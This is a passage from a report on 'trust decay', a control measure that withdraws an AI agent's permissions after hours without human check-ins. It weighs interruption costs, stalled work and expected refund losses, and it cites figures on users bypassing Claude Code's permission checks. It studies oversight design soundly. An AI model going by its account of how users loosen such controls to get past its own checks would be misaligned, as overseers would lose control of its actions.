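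### Rationing interruptions

More frequent check-ins shorten the time a fault can run, but they also use up the attention that makes them worthwhile. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar trade-off in *Ask Less, Ask Better* by giving agents an "interruption budget", a limit on how many optional questions they could ask their users. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, on shopping and customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked.

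They also measured how much attention the questions required. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent didn't need to ask it. A language model assigns the extra amounts. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost on the tasks | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
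|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With these limits, the agents kept 86% to 94% of their original scores. These figures understate how much the limits hurt performance, because the agents could earn much of the score without asking anything. When allowed only one question, they lost about half of the improvement that came from asking.

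Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost by only 16%. The budgets worked less well on research tasks, where limits of one to eight questions cut the attention cost by 15.6% and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

In a separate test, two people compared pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. When they picked one as more tiring, it was the one scored as demanding more attention 75% of the time. Needless questions explained their judgments much better than long ones did. This is a problem for check-ins on a fixed schedule, because a request every two hours will often come when there is nothing to decide.

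These results apply only loosely to trust decay. The study measured task success, not safety, and confirmations that a company's policy required didn't count towards the limit on questions. An agent that had used up its questions carried on without asking, whereas an agent under trust decay loses permissions when nobody answers.

### The cost of stalled work

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that under the product's standard approval settings, users can't start a large task and walk away. Trust decay causes the same problem later in the task. Suppose an agent starts an eight-hour job at 6 p.m. and loses permission to change files after two hours. It waits from 8 p.m. until somebody arrives at 9 a.m., then finishes at 3 p.m. instead of 2 a.m. If the job is to move customer records to a new database, the records may be split between the old and new systems overnight, and staff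 may not know which version is correct.

The value of the delay depends partly on whether the company already has a cap. Suppose the refund agent runs alone for 15 hours a night, with the same hourly fault rate (1 in 1,000) and hourly loss ($3,000) as in the weekend calculation. The expected loss is about $338 a night. If the agent loses its refund permission after two hours, the expected loss falls to $6, a saving of about $332.

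If a $5,000 cap already limits each night's loss, the expected loss without trust decay is about $71, and withdrawing the refund permission after two hours saves only about $65. If delayed refunds cost the retailer $100 a night in complaints and staff time, trust decay is worthwhile without the cap but not with it. The calculation includes only money, so trust decay could still be worthwhile for harms that a dollar cap doesn't cover, such as leaked records.

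A company can reduce the disruption by withdrawing only the most dangerous permissions. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. A time limit that blocked only those actions might leave most work untouched, but it would still stop a refund agent, whose main job is to make payments that the retailer may not get back.

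Users who find a control disruptive are likely to loosen it or switch it off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have bypassed its permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. There would probably be similar pressure to loosen trust decay. If a company sets the clock to 24 hours to avoid interrupting overnight jobs, the agent that starts issuing wrong refunds at 6 p.m. on Friday can continue until 6 p.m. on Saturday and pay out $72,000.

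No published trial seems to have tested narrowing AI agents' permissions over time, so it is unclear how much harm this would prevent, how much work it would stall, or which interval would be best. A useful trial would compare agents with fixed permissions to agents with shrinking ones, using the same tasks and the same cap. It would also make some agents wait between actions, to separate the effect of elapsed time from that of the number of steps.
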